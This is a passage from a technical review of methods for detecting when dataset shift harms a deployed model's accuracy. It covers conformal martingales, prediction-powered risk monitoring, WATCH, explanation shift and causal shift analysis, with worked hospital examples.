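The comparison on synthetic shifts is not entirely fair, because the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that used true errors. So of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the flagged-share method but only 1,218 for the plug-in method. When harmful shifts are rarer, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the detector is equally good.

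The census results are more convincing because both methods had to detect the same thing, a rise in the model's error. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. When the flagged-share method raised an alarm, it did so an average of about 430 cases after the shift began. The plug-in method almost never raised one.

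With a power of 0.48, the monitor missed 52 of every 100 harmful shifts. If a hospital faced 100 harmful shifts and 100 benign ones, and about 2% of alarms were false, it would get about 49 alarms, 48 of them correct. Of the 151 shifts without an alarm, 52 would be harmful, or about one in three. An operator should therefore take alarms seriously but not treat their absence as evidence that the model is safe. Some of the missed shifts may have mattered little, though, because with a tolerance of zero even a tiny rise in error counted as harmful.

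Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with the Detectron on the health data. With the largest batches, their method had a power of 0.74, and 4% of its alarms were false. The Detectron had a power of 0.98, but 60% of its alarms were false. This is weak evidence against the Detectron, because something in the setup probably violated the conditions for its calibration. On batches of 100 cases drawn before any shift began, the Detectron raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 runs (66%), when its calibration should keep that rate near 5%.

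### Correcting predicted losses with a few true outcomes

Zhang and colleagues developed prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many unlabeled cases with a few labeled ones. A second model guesses the true outcome of each case, and comparing the deployed model's prediction with this guess gives a predicted loss. The labeled cases show how far the predicted losses are from the true ones. For example:

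1. On 3,000 unlabeled patients, the predicted loss averages 8%.
2. The hospital learns the outcomes of 200 other patients, chosen at random. Their true loss averages 14% and their predicted loss averages 9%, so the predictions are five points too low.
3. The estimated risk is 8 + 5 = 13%.

The labeled patients alone would give an estimate of 14%. Their predicted loss is a point higher than the unlabeled patients', which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly harder cases. The method adjusts for this difference.

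The general formula includes a weight η for the predictions:

estimated risk = η × (average predicted loss on unlabeled cases) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on labeled cases.

The example gives the predictions a weight of η = 1, while η = 0 ignores them. For any weight chosen in advance, the predicted losses cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is. Zhang and colleagues set the weight using the previous 60 time steps, giving the predictions more weight when they have tracked the true losses well.

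They then build a confidence sequence around the estimate and use the same alarm rule as the fully labeled test. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit for any type of shift and any second model. However, the labeled cases must represent the current patients. If doctors review only suspicious cases, the correction will usually be too large. The test also tracks the running risk, so a long period of good performance delays its alarm.

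The labeled correction would help with both failures of the label-free method in the earlier table. When outcomes change, the predicted losses stay the same, but the labeled patients reveal the extra eight points of error. When unusual but easy patients arrive, the labeled cases show that the model is right about them. Seeing either result clearly still takes enough labels, because 200 labels alone would leave a margin of error of more than five points.

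### How many labels the predictions save

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each time step, usually allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs, and the classifier's risk passed the limit at about step 600. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the test using only labels. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the experiment.

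In another experiment, researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the risk passed the limit at about step 280. On average, the alarm came at about step 500 with predicted answers and 530 without them. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied the predictions, the average fell to about 450.

These savings are modest. With one label per step, the predictions saved about 40 of 800 labels on the photographs and 30 to 80 of 530 on the questions. One reason is that subtracting predicted losses widens the range of possible values at each step, which widens the confidence sequence. The predictions help only if they reduce the noise enough to outweigh this.

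Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a rule for an estimate made at one point in time. When unlabeled cases greatly outnumber labeled ones, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the predicted and true scores. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, so 128 labels combined with predictions would give about the same precision as 200 labels alone. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. In the synthetic experiments of Amoukou and colleagues, the error estimators explained 10% to 26% of the variation in the true error, so they would save roughly that share of labels on similar data.

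Weak predictions can even make the estimate worse, because the hospital has to estimate the best weight from its few labels, which adds noise. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The minimum correlation is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. They also show that using the same labels both to choose the weight and to estimate the average can make confidence intervals too narrow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing each weight from earlier data only.

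### Choosing which cases to label, and when

A hospital can also get more from its labels by labeling more of the cases where predictions are least reliable. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, label each case with a probability proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. They divide each correction by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. If the hospital labels 50% of difficult patients and 5% of routine ones, each correction for a routine patient counts ten times as much as one for a difficult patient. This works well when the expected errors are roughly right. If a concept shift affects mostly routine patients, the estimate remains unbiased but becomes very noisy, because it depends on a few heavily weighted labels.

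Waiting for the next label also delays detection. If a hospital labels every hundredth case and the model fails just after a labeled case, the next label comes 100 cases later. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, any rule that decides when to label using only past labels has a worst-case wait of about 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases the operator can label. This wait adds to the time needed to collect evidence.

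Requesting more labels when the inputs change can reveal harm sooner. Cao's method compares the average input in each block of cases with the source average and requests every label in the next block if the two look different. Only the labels can trigger an alarm, so an input shift alone can't cause a false one. Cao tested the method on census data, using models trained in California to predict income and travel time to work. For natural harmful shifts, the best of three rules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's method to detect the harm.

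The input trigger did badly when Cao changed the model's losses without changing the inputs. On the income task with a 1% label budget, it missed the harm in 153 of 500 runs, even after 200,000 cases. A rule based on past labels detected the harm in every run, after about 4,900 cases on average. A hybrid of the two also detected it in every run but took about 9,600 cases, because it split the label budget between them.

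Benign shifts can also make the input trigger request a very large share of the labels. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The income model's error fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. In Washington, the trigger still requested about 99.8% of all labels, because the budget limited requests only on data like California's. Cao reduced the number of requests with a version that resets its input trigger, but tested that version only on the income task.

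## Can a monitor adapt to benign shift and raise an alarm only when adapting fails?

A monitor that keeps comparing new cases with the original data will react to a benign shift for as long as it lasts, as Cao's input trigger did in Washington. It could instead adjust the original data to match the new inputs, and raise an alarm only if the new outcomes still don't fit. This prevents many unnecessary alarms, but the monitor can also adapt to a shift that has made the model much worse.

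### Betting that the order of the data matters

Suppose a hospital scores how badly the model's prediction fits each patient's outcome, for example by the size of the error. A new patient's conformal p-value is the share of all patients so far whose score is higher, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error gives a p-value near 0.

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent cases from one distribution. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale is a bet that they aren't. After each case, the gambler multiplies their capital by

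1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If errors grow so much that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the capital passes 100 after about 21 cases. If the data are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 100 to 1%.

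Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, proposed using this bet to decide when to retrain a model. They trained several models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red ones. The median alarm came after 55 red wines with a small neural network and after 156 with a support vector model. The neural network's accuracy also fell the most, so in this case the alarm came fastest for the model that the shift harmed most.

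However, the null hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, not that the model is as accurate as before. If a shift makes the errors smaller, the new p-values cluster near 1 and a bet on high p-values wins. Vovk and colleagues note that a model robust to a covariate shift won't set off the alarm, but this depends on the score. Their fastest alarm, after 29 wines, came from a score that ignored the outcomes and measured only how far each wine was from the nearest training example. Because this score tests only the inputs, it would have raised the same alarm if the model had predicted red wines perfectly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies such martingales to safety classifiers and acknowledges that benign drift violates the assumption behind its limit on false alarms.

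### How WATCH reweights past cases

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, changed the null hypothesis to allow for covariate shift. Their monitor runs two martingales:

1. The input martingale uses the distance from each new input to the nearest training example, and needs no outcomes.
2. The main martingale uses the size of the model's errors. At first it gives every past case the same weight.
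3. When the input martingale passes a set level, the monitor starts training a domain classifier. It converts the classifier's output into density ratios and updates them as cases arrive.
4. From then on, each case counts in proportion to its density ratio. If no two scores are equal, the new p-value is

(total weight of past cases with a higher score + u × weight of the new case) / total weight,

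where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

5. The monitor raises an alarm when the main martingale passes its threshold, such as 100.

If the weights are right and the relation of outcome to input hasn't changed, the p-values should again be spread evenly, and the gambler can't expect to gain. An alarm is therefore evidence of concept shift or of wrong weights. Prinster and colleagues use the input martingale to tell the two apart:

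| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Low | Covariate shift that the weights have corrected |
| **High** | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| **Low** | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is less reliable when several things change at once. If a flu season brings in different patients while a new drug changes their outcomes, both martingales may rise, and the hospital would attribute the problem to the change in patients and overlook the drug. The input martingale may also be low only because the input shift is too small to detect yet.

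### A harmful shift that counts as benign

WATCH also adapts the model's prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true outcome a set share of the time, such as 90%. It sets their width from past errors, weighted the same way. Prinster and colleagues call a shift benign if the intervals still contain the outcome as often as intended without having to include every possible outcome. This definition differs from the one based on risk and tolerance.

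In the earlier example, model 2's error rises from 13% to 37% when group B grows from 20% to 80% of patients. The correct weights are 0.25 for group A and 4 for group B. In the reweighted past data, the model is wrong on 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 45% = 37% of cases, the same as in the new data. The p-values are spread evenly, so WATCH has at most about a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm, although the model now makes almost three times as many mistakes. The prediction intervals would reflect the greater uncertainty, but that only helps if doctors use them.

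To remedy this, the hospital can use the same weights to estimate the model's current risk, here 37%, and compare that estimate with its tolerance. It should do this even when the main martingale stays low.

### Fewer unnecessary alarms, and faster detection

Prinster and colleagues tested a benign shift with data from an American survey of medical spending. After 500 test cases, they made younger and better educated people more common. The ordinary prediction intervals then contained the true outcome more often than the intended 90%, yet the unweighted martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm. Data on bicycle rentals and superconductors gave similar results.

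When the researchers mixed slightly corrupted photographs with clean ones to create a benign shift, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the unweighted martingale. With handwritten digits, the averages were 7.3 and 25.4. In the photographs, WATCH missed slightly more shifts than the martingale at the mildest level of corruption and slightly fewer at the most severe. The comparison gives WATCH an advantage, though, because the researchers added some corrupted images to its reference data to help it estimate the weights. That would make corrupted images look less unusual even without reweighting.

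The concept-shift experiments compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests, which tracked how often the outcome fell outside the prediction interval. The table shows the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm. The single-start tests limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the restarted tests guaranteed an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

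| | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WATCH, single start** | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| **Unweighted martingale, single start** | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| **Risk test, single start** | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| **WATCH, restarted** | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| **Risk test, restarted** | 111 | 154 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the risk test with a single start, but the gap mostly disappeared when both restarted. WATCH can also use any change in the distribution of errors as evidence, including an improvement, while the risk test has to show that the intervals fail more often.

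The shifts in this experiment began only 100 cases after deployment. This suits a gambler who starts once and never restarts, because a gambler loses capital while nothing changes. When Vovk and colleagues simulated a million exchangeable cases, the median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so they recommend restarting the bets when a monitor will run for a long time.

### Labels, density ratios and overlap

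The main martingale needs the true outcome of each case it tests, so late outcomes delay its alarm.

The domain classifier must also be able to represent the shift. Prinster and colleagues ran a simulation in which no straight line separated old inputs from new ones. When they estimated the weights with logistic regression, which can only separate inputs with a straight line, WATCH raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals contained the outcome more often than intended. When they used a small neural network instead, WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. An alarm can therefore occur because the monitor needs a better classifier, even if the model doesn't need retraining.

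Reweighting fails when the new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones. Suppose a hospital has past data only on patients aged 18 to 52, and an 85-year-old arrives. The past patients' weights add up to 200, and the new patient's weight is 50, or 20% of the total. When that share is 10% or more, the past data can't rule out any outcome at the 90% level. A 90% interval therefore has to include every possible outcome, so it is always correct but useless for prediction.

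WATCH deliberately penalizes this case by setting u to 0, which lowers the p-value. If many such patients arrive, a bet on low p-values will win. With a 20% share each time, the capital would typically pass 100 after about 64 patients, even if the model's errors on them were no larger than on the reweighted past patients. The alarm is a reasonable warning that the hospital lacks comparable data, but it doesn't show that the model has gotten worse.

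### Monitoring a model that adapts itself

In test-time adaptation, a model updates its parameters during use, based on new inputs without labels. One common method, TENT, adjusts the model so that its predictions on each new batch become more confident. This often helps with corrupted images, but it can make the model confidently wrong. In the worst case, called collapse, the model gives nearly every input the same label.

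Schirmer and colleagues designed their label-free monitor for such models. It flags cases where the model is uncertain and compares the changing model's running risk with the original model's source risk. TENT makes the model more confident, so a fixed uncertainty cutoff would stop working. After every update, they therefore run the new model on 1,000 labeled source cases and choose the cutoff that best separates its mistakes from its correct predictions. The limit on false alarms still depends on their weaker assumption about false discoveries.

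The experiments covered four adaptation methods on four streams of images, with a tolerance of five points and the chance of a false alarm capped at 20%. The monitor raised alarms on the two streams where the true risk exceeded the tolerance and none on the two where it stayed within it. With very noisy photographs, every alarm came within 25 batches of 32 images.

Those alarms show that the monitor can detect harm in an adapting model, but not that it can detect harm *caused* by adaptation. To test this, Schirmer and colleagues made TENT collapse by setting its learning rate very high on slightly noisy photographs. The monitor raised an alarm shortly after the true risk passed the limit. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of failure in one setting. A collapsed model also fails on the labeled source cases, so the new cutoff probably flags almost everything. The monitor wouldn't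 have this signal if an update harmed only the new cases.

The monitor also failed for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. These methods made the model's uncertainty too similar across images, and the monitor raised no alarm under severe noise. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class's typical features gave a tighter bound.

### Slow harm can become the new normal

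An adapting monitor can also adapt to harmful shift. An ordinary conformal martingale adds each new case to its reference data. Suppose a model's error jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 cases. After another 9,000 cases, the error in the reference data is 28%, so a new mistake no longer looks unusual. Vovk and colleagues saw this "decay" in one of their tests, where the martingale's capital stopped growing roughly 900 cases after the data switched to red wines. If harm builds up gradually, the reference data can absorb much of it before the capital is large enough to raise an alarm.

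WATCH stops adding cases to its reference data once it starts to adapt, which protects the data from contamination by shifted cases. But a pure concept shift doesn't change the input distribution, so it never triggers the adaptation. WATCH then keeps adding cases, and a slow concept shift can contaminate the reference data.

A fixed reference set avoids contamination but introduces a chance bias into every p-value. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues that reduces each bet's winnings to allow for this uncertainty. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a bet gains only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043. The older method's median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unchanged cases. Liu and colleagues spread the starting capital over bets that begin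 at different times, and detected shifts two to five times as fast as the older method after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases. Their scores come from inputs alone, so the method detects drift without showing whether it is harmful.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that adaptation can hide a change. They took three forecasting models and added a component that corrects each forecast by learning from recent outcomes. They then introduced a sustained change into five data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather. Within 960 steps, a restarted test raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when applied to the original models' errors and in none when applied to the adapted models' errors.

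The lack of alarms was partly justified on four of the streams, because the adapted models' error after the change was 16% to 73% of the original models' error. On the weather stream, it was 2 to 323 times the original models' error. Even without an added change, the adapted models did worse than the originals in 29 of 30 comparisons when outcomes arrived with a realistic delay. An operator should therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model, monitor its errors for changes, and compare them with the adapted model's errors to check that adapting still helps.

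Han and colleagues also found that overlapping forecasts can cause false alarms even when the model is fixed. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes, and their errors were not exchangeable. In a simulation with no shift, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. A hospital that predicts each day whether a patient will die within two weeks has the same problem, since consecutive predictions share 13 of their 14 days. In the simulation, testing only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a fixed model. The hospital could similarly test one prediction per patient.

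## Do drift measures that account for what the model uses predict harm better?

Comparing an adapted model with a frozen copy requires recent outcomes. An operator without them can still improve on an ordinary drift test, which gives a feature the model hardly uses the same weight as the one it relies on most. Several measures that account for what the model uses prevent some false alarms. However, harm depends on where the model makes mistakes, and a feature can strongly influence predictions but have little to do with the mistakes.

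### Weighting drift by feature importance

The simplest measure multiplies the drift in each feature by the feature's importance:

weighted drift = sum over features of importance × drift.

Many models built from decision trees have feature importances, computed after training, that measure how much the model relied on each feature and are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose age has an importance of 0.9 and a drift of 0.02, while ward number has an importance of 0.1 and a drift of 0.5. The weighted drift is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the plain average is 0.26. Swapping the two drifts raises the weighted drift to 0.452 but leaves the plain average at 0.26.

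Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) tested this measure on a year of encrypted internet traffic in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*. Their model identifies the service behind each connection, mainly from the sizes, directions and timing of its packets. They trained it on the first week and compared new traffic with the reference data. The table shows the number of alarms and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

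| | Alarms, weighted | Alarms, unweighted | F1, weighted | F1, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model never retrained** | 191 | 335 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| **Model retrained after each alarm** | 33 | 28 | 0.857 | 0.856 |

Weighting removed 144 alarms for the model that was never retrained, but many of those alarms may have been correct. The model's F1 score dropped sharply in March, after a change in the monitoring equipment, and the first week's training data became unusable. Weighting also lowered the average drift score from 0.086 to 0.053, so a fixed threshold would produce fewer alarms even if the weights were no better at detecting harm.

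The retrained model gives a fairer comparison because the alarms affect its results. Weighting led to five more retrainings and raised the average F1 score by only 0.002. Retraining clearly helped, but the study doesn't compare retraining after alarms with retraining 33 times on a fixed schedule. Soukup and colleagues also report that between some alarms, for example from May to July, the F1 score fell while the drift score hardly changed.

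### When importance is misleading

An important feature can shift within a range where the model's predictions are constant. Suppose a decision tree gives the same risk to every patient under 50, and a hospital whose patients are all under 50 starts to see much younger ones. If age has a drift of 0.5 and an importance of 0.9, it adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the score, although the predicted risk stays the same. If the true risk is also constant in this range, the shift is benign.

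Importances can also be out of date. A test for a rare infection may have an importance of 0.01 because almost every source patient tested negative. If 30% of patients test positive in an outbreak, the model's predictions for those patients depend heavily on the test, but a drift of 0.3 in the test's results adds only 0.003 to the weighted score. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the new model may rely on different features. In Soukup and colleagues' published procedure, the operator sets the weights once, before monitoring begins, and no step updates them when the model is retrained.

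Finally, a feature with zero importance can still help detect harm. In the earlier example, the model doesn't use smoking status but makes more mistakes on smokers, so weighting by importance would remove the one feature that reveals the harm.

### Monitoring each feature's contribution

A feature attribution is the contribution of one feature to one prediction. The most common kind is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, it is simply

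contribution = coefficient × (feature value − average value).

If a model adds half a point of risk per year of age and the average patient is 60, age contributes +10 points for an 80-year-old. For each case, the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare contributions instead of raw inputs:

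1. Calculate the contributions for source cases not used in training, and for the new cases.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell from the contributions whether a case is old or new.
3. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, conclude that the model is using the new inputs as before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients show which contributions have changed.

This solves two of the problems with fixed importances. Moving patients within a flat range doesn't change their contributions, and the infection test's contributions grow as soon as more patients test positive. Features the model doesn't use contribute zero, so renumbering the wards doesn't trigger an alarm if ward number is one of them.

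Contributions can also reveal changes in how features vary together. In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, KS tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the features, but below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for their contributions. The contributions shift because each is roughly half the product, and the product's average rises from 0 to 0.2.

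The experiment measured whether the shift was detected, not whether the model lost accuracy. The relation between the features and the outcome stayed the same, so the model's error may hardly have changed. In another of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the model adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and the two ranges then swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the distribution of each feature's contribution changes. Mougan and colleagues use this to show that monitoring contributions can detect a change that monitoring predictions would miss. But if the outcome is still the sum of the two features, the model is exactly as accurate as before, and an operator who cares about harm would get a false alarm.

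The method can also miss changes in which features occur together when the model only adds up their effects. In the earlier example, half of the patients take drug A and half take drug B, and later half take both and the rest take neither. If the model adds five points of risk for each drug, the formula above gives each drug a contribution of +2.5 points for half of the patients and −2.5 for the other half, both before and after the change. Tests on one contribution at a time therefore detect no change, and no straight line separates the old pairs of contributions from the new ones. The predictions are worth testing too, because they change from the same risk for everyone to two groups ten points apart.

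Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't overcome the known limits on predicting a model's decline without labels, but it gives hints about how a shift interacts with the model.

### Amazon's ranking score

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial service that monitors attributions, among other things. They say that a feature gaining or losing influence can be an early sign that a model is getting worse. The service ranks the features by their average contribution, ignoring the sign, and compares the ranking in live data with the one in the training data. Its score is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from web search:

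score = sum of a(live feature i)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ sum of a(training feature i)/log₂(i + 1),

where "feature i" is the feature in position i of each ranking, and a is its average contribution in the *training* data. The score is 1 when the rankings match, and the service raises an alarm when it falls below 0.9.

Suppose the average contributions in training are 0.6 for age, 0.3 for blood pressure and 0.1 for a kidney test.

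| Live contributions (age, blood pressure, kidney test) | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3, 0.6, 0.1** | 0.87 | Yes |
| **0.6, 0.1, 0.3** | 0.97 | No |
| **0.36, 0.33, 0.31** | 1.00 | No |
| **1.2, 0.6, 0.2** | 1.00 | No |

In the third row, the kidney test has become about as influential as age, but the order hasn't changed, so the score can't detect the shift. In the last row, every contribution has doubled, which also leaves the order unchanged. This could happen if a hospital began to receive patients with much more extreme values. A ranking is easy to explain to a non-expert, but an operator should also track the size of the contributions.

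### Watching cases near the decision boundary

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) tracks the share of cases that fall near the classifier's decision boundary. For a model that outputs probabilities, this could be the share of predictions between 40% and 60%. When the share rises or falls too far from its usual value, the operator labels a batch of cases and confirms the alarm only if accuracy has dropped.

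Tracking the share of cases near the decision boundary ignores many irrelevant changes. The share stays the same if very healthy patients replace fairly healthy ones, or if a feature the model doesn't use changes. It is also related to harm, because risk rises when cases with a high expected loss become more common, and these are often near the boundary. Suppose a model is wrong on 45% of cases near the boundary and 5% of the others. If the share near the boundary grows from 12% to 30%, the error rate rises from 9.8% to 17%.

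The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay fixed. Fraudsters who make their payments look ordinary move away from the boundary, so the model's worst mistakes fall outside the monitored region. The share of inputs in that region can also change because the task has become easier, as probably happened at the hospital where a new scanner made the cancer model more confident. The label check would show that this alarm was false, so the method needs that check.

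### Detecting harm in tabular foundation models

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues separate whether the data have shifted from how much accuracy has changed. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. To classify a new patient, it takes the patient's data and a table of past patients with known outcomes, and returns class probabilities without further training. The same network serves every task, so training a second one for a disagreement test would be impractical.

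The researchers' monitor, CALD, adjusts only the decoder, the last layers that turn the network's internal features into probabilities:

1. Set aside 128 labeled source cases as an "anchor".
2. Take a batch of 128 new cases and record the model's predictions.
3. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor's true labels and contradict its own recorded predictions on the new cases. The loss for the new cases is the Detectron's.
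4. Record the final loss on the anchor, then reset the decoder.
5. Raise an alarm if this loss is lower than about 95% of the losses from 50 calibration runs on source batches.

A *low* anchor loss indicates a shift because contradicting familiar cases interferes with classifying the anchor correctly. In each step, the anchor loss changes by about

−η × (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e),

where η is the step size and g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. If the new cases resemble the anchor, the two goals conflict and g_a · g_e is negative. With ‖g_a‖² = 1 and g_a · g_e = −0.8, the anchor loss falls at only a fifth of its normal speed. If the new cases have very different features, the product is closer to zero and the loss falls faster.

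This signal indicates shift, but its size is a poor guide to harm. With TabPFN, one of the two PFNs tested, the average gap in anchor loss between source and shifted data was 0.35 for a hospital readmission shift that improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but 0.07 for a tissue image shift that reduced accuracy by 8.9 points. The proof that shifted data give a lower anchor loss also requires an extreme shift. Its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it, although the gradient conflict behind it did appear on nine of them.

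Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a separate estimate of the accuracy gap:

estimated gap = average probability of the true label on source cases − average highest class probability on new cases.

The idea is that the first term approximates source accuracy and the second approximates accuracy on the new data. The derivation assumes that:

- the model is well calibrated on source data;
- the new data are a mixture of source cases and very distant cases, and the PFN gives all the distant cases the same prediction;
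- the model's confidence in that prediction matches how often it is right.

Nobody can check the last assumption without labels, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose source accuracy is 90%, 30% of the new cases are distant, and the model is 60% confident about those. The estimated gap is 0.3 × (90 − 60) = 9 points. If the model is right about only 20% of the distant cases, the true gap is 21 points.

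The first term also has a bias that the paper does not account for. If a perfectly calibrated two-class model is 80% confident about every patient, its accuracy is 80%, but the average probability it gives to the true label is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The estimated gap would be −12 points even when nothing has changed. Using the highest class probability in both terms would fix this, and so would setting the alarm threshold on source batches.

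### Benign and harmful shifts compared

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they compared alarms with measured accuracy on both benign and harmful shifts. Soukup and colleagues measured F1 scores, but not whether individual alarms matched performance losses. The table averages the TabPFN results with fixed settings over seven benign and eight harmful shifts. The averages for the confidence drop alone come from the study's results for each dataset.

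| Alarm rule | No alarm on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift signal** | 50% | 80% |
| **Confidence drop** | 76% | 97% |
| **Both required** | 83% | 77% |

The confidence drop alone did better than the shift signal alone on both kinds of shift. Nguyen and colleagues emphasize that requiring both signals reduces false alarms with little loss of detection compared with the shift signal alone. Compared with the confidence drop alone, requiring both prevented a few more false alarms but missed many more harmful shifts. The confidence drop also takes much less computation, since it needs only the model's ordinary predictions, while the shift signal took 8.4 seconds per batch on a powerful graphics processor. Only the shift signal has a proven limit on false alarms when there is no shift, about 7% with 50 calibration runs. That limit requires settings fixed in advance,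 but the paper's main results use settings chosen using known shifted data.

Two benign shifts show why the signals behave differently. The first is the shift in the Adult Income census data described earlier, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The anchor loss separated source batches from new ones perfectly, but CALD's shift signal raised no alarm with either PFN because the loss rose and the test flags only low values. The missing alarm therefore doesn't show that CALD can recognize a benign shift. The theory doesn't predict the rise, so an operator shouldn't count on it for other benign shifts.

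In the Diabetes Readmission data, the source cases were emergency admissions and the new cases were planned admissions. Accuracy rose slightly on the new cases, but the anchor loss fell and the shift signal raised an alarm for 92% of batches with TabPFN and 100% with TabICL, the other PFN. In the fixed-settings experiment, also requiring a drop in confidence removed all of these alarms.

The confidence drop failed on the Bank Marketing data, which cover calls to customers before and after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised an alarm every time, and requiring both signals still raised alarms on 77% of batches. Accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the study's threshold of about 4.8, so an operator willing to accept a drop of only four points would have wanted those alarms.

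Part of CALD's advantage over existing detectors on benign shifts may come from testing in only one direction. The researchers set the direction of the existing detectors' scores so that each AUROC was at least 0.5. This probably explains why the existing confidence-based detector always raised an alarm on the Adult Income data, while a test for a drop in confidence never did.

The confidence drop would still miss real harm if the model were overconfident, and neither signal can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

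## Can harmful shifts be anticipated from how the data are produced?

The monitors described so far detect changes only after they appear in the data, but a hospital can partly anticipate harmful shifts because it often knows in advance what could change. For example, doctors at another site may order tests more freely, or a laboratory may replace its equipment. If the hospital also knows how such changes affect the model's inputs, it can work out which ones would make the predictions wrong, and sometimes by how much. This requires assumptions about causes that the hospital's data can't fully confirm.

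### Causal graphs with changeable mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of how the data come about. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the example of a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. The graph has five arrows:

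- **Age → disease**, because the risk of the disease depends on age.
- **Age → order** and **disease → order**, because doctors order the test when they suspect illness.
- **Disease → result** and **order → result**, because the disease affects the result, and there is no result without an order.

A variable's mechanism is the rule that produces it from its direct causes. For the order, this is P(order | age, disease), the hospital's ordering policy. The analyst adds a square labeled "hospital" with an arrow into "order" to show that this policy can differ between hospitals or over time. If a variable has no such square, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same everywhere.

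Information can flow along a path of arrows in either direction. A path is active if information gets through, which depends on the model's inputs:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information flows between A and C unless B is an input.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information flows only if B, or something B causes, is an input or determines which cases enter the data.

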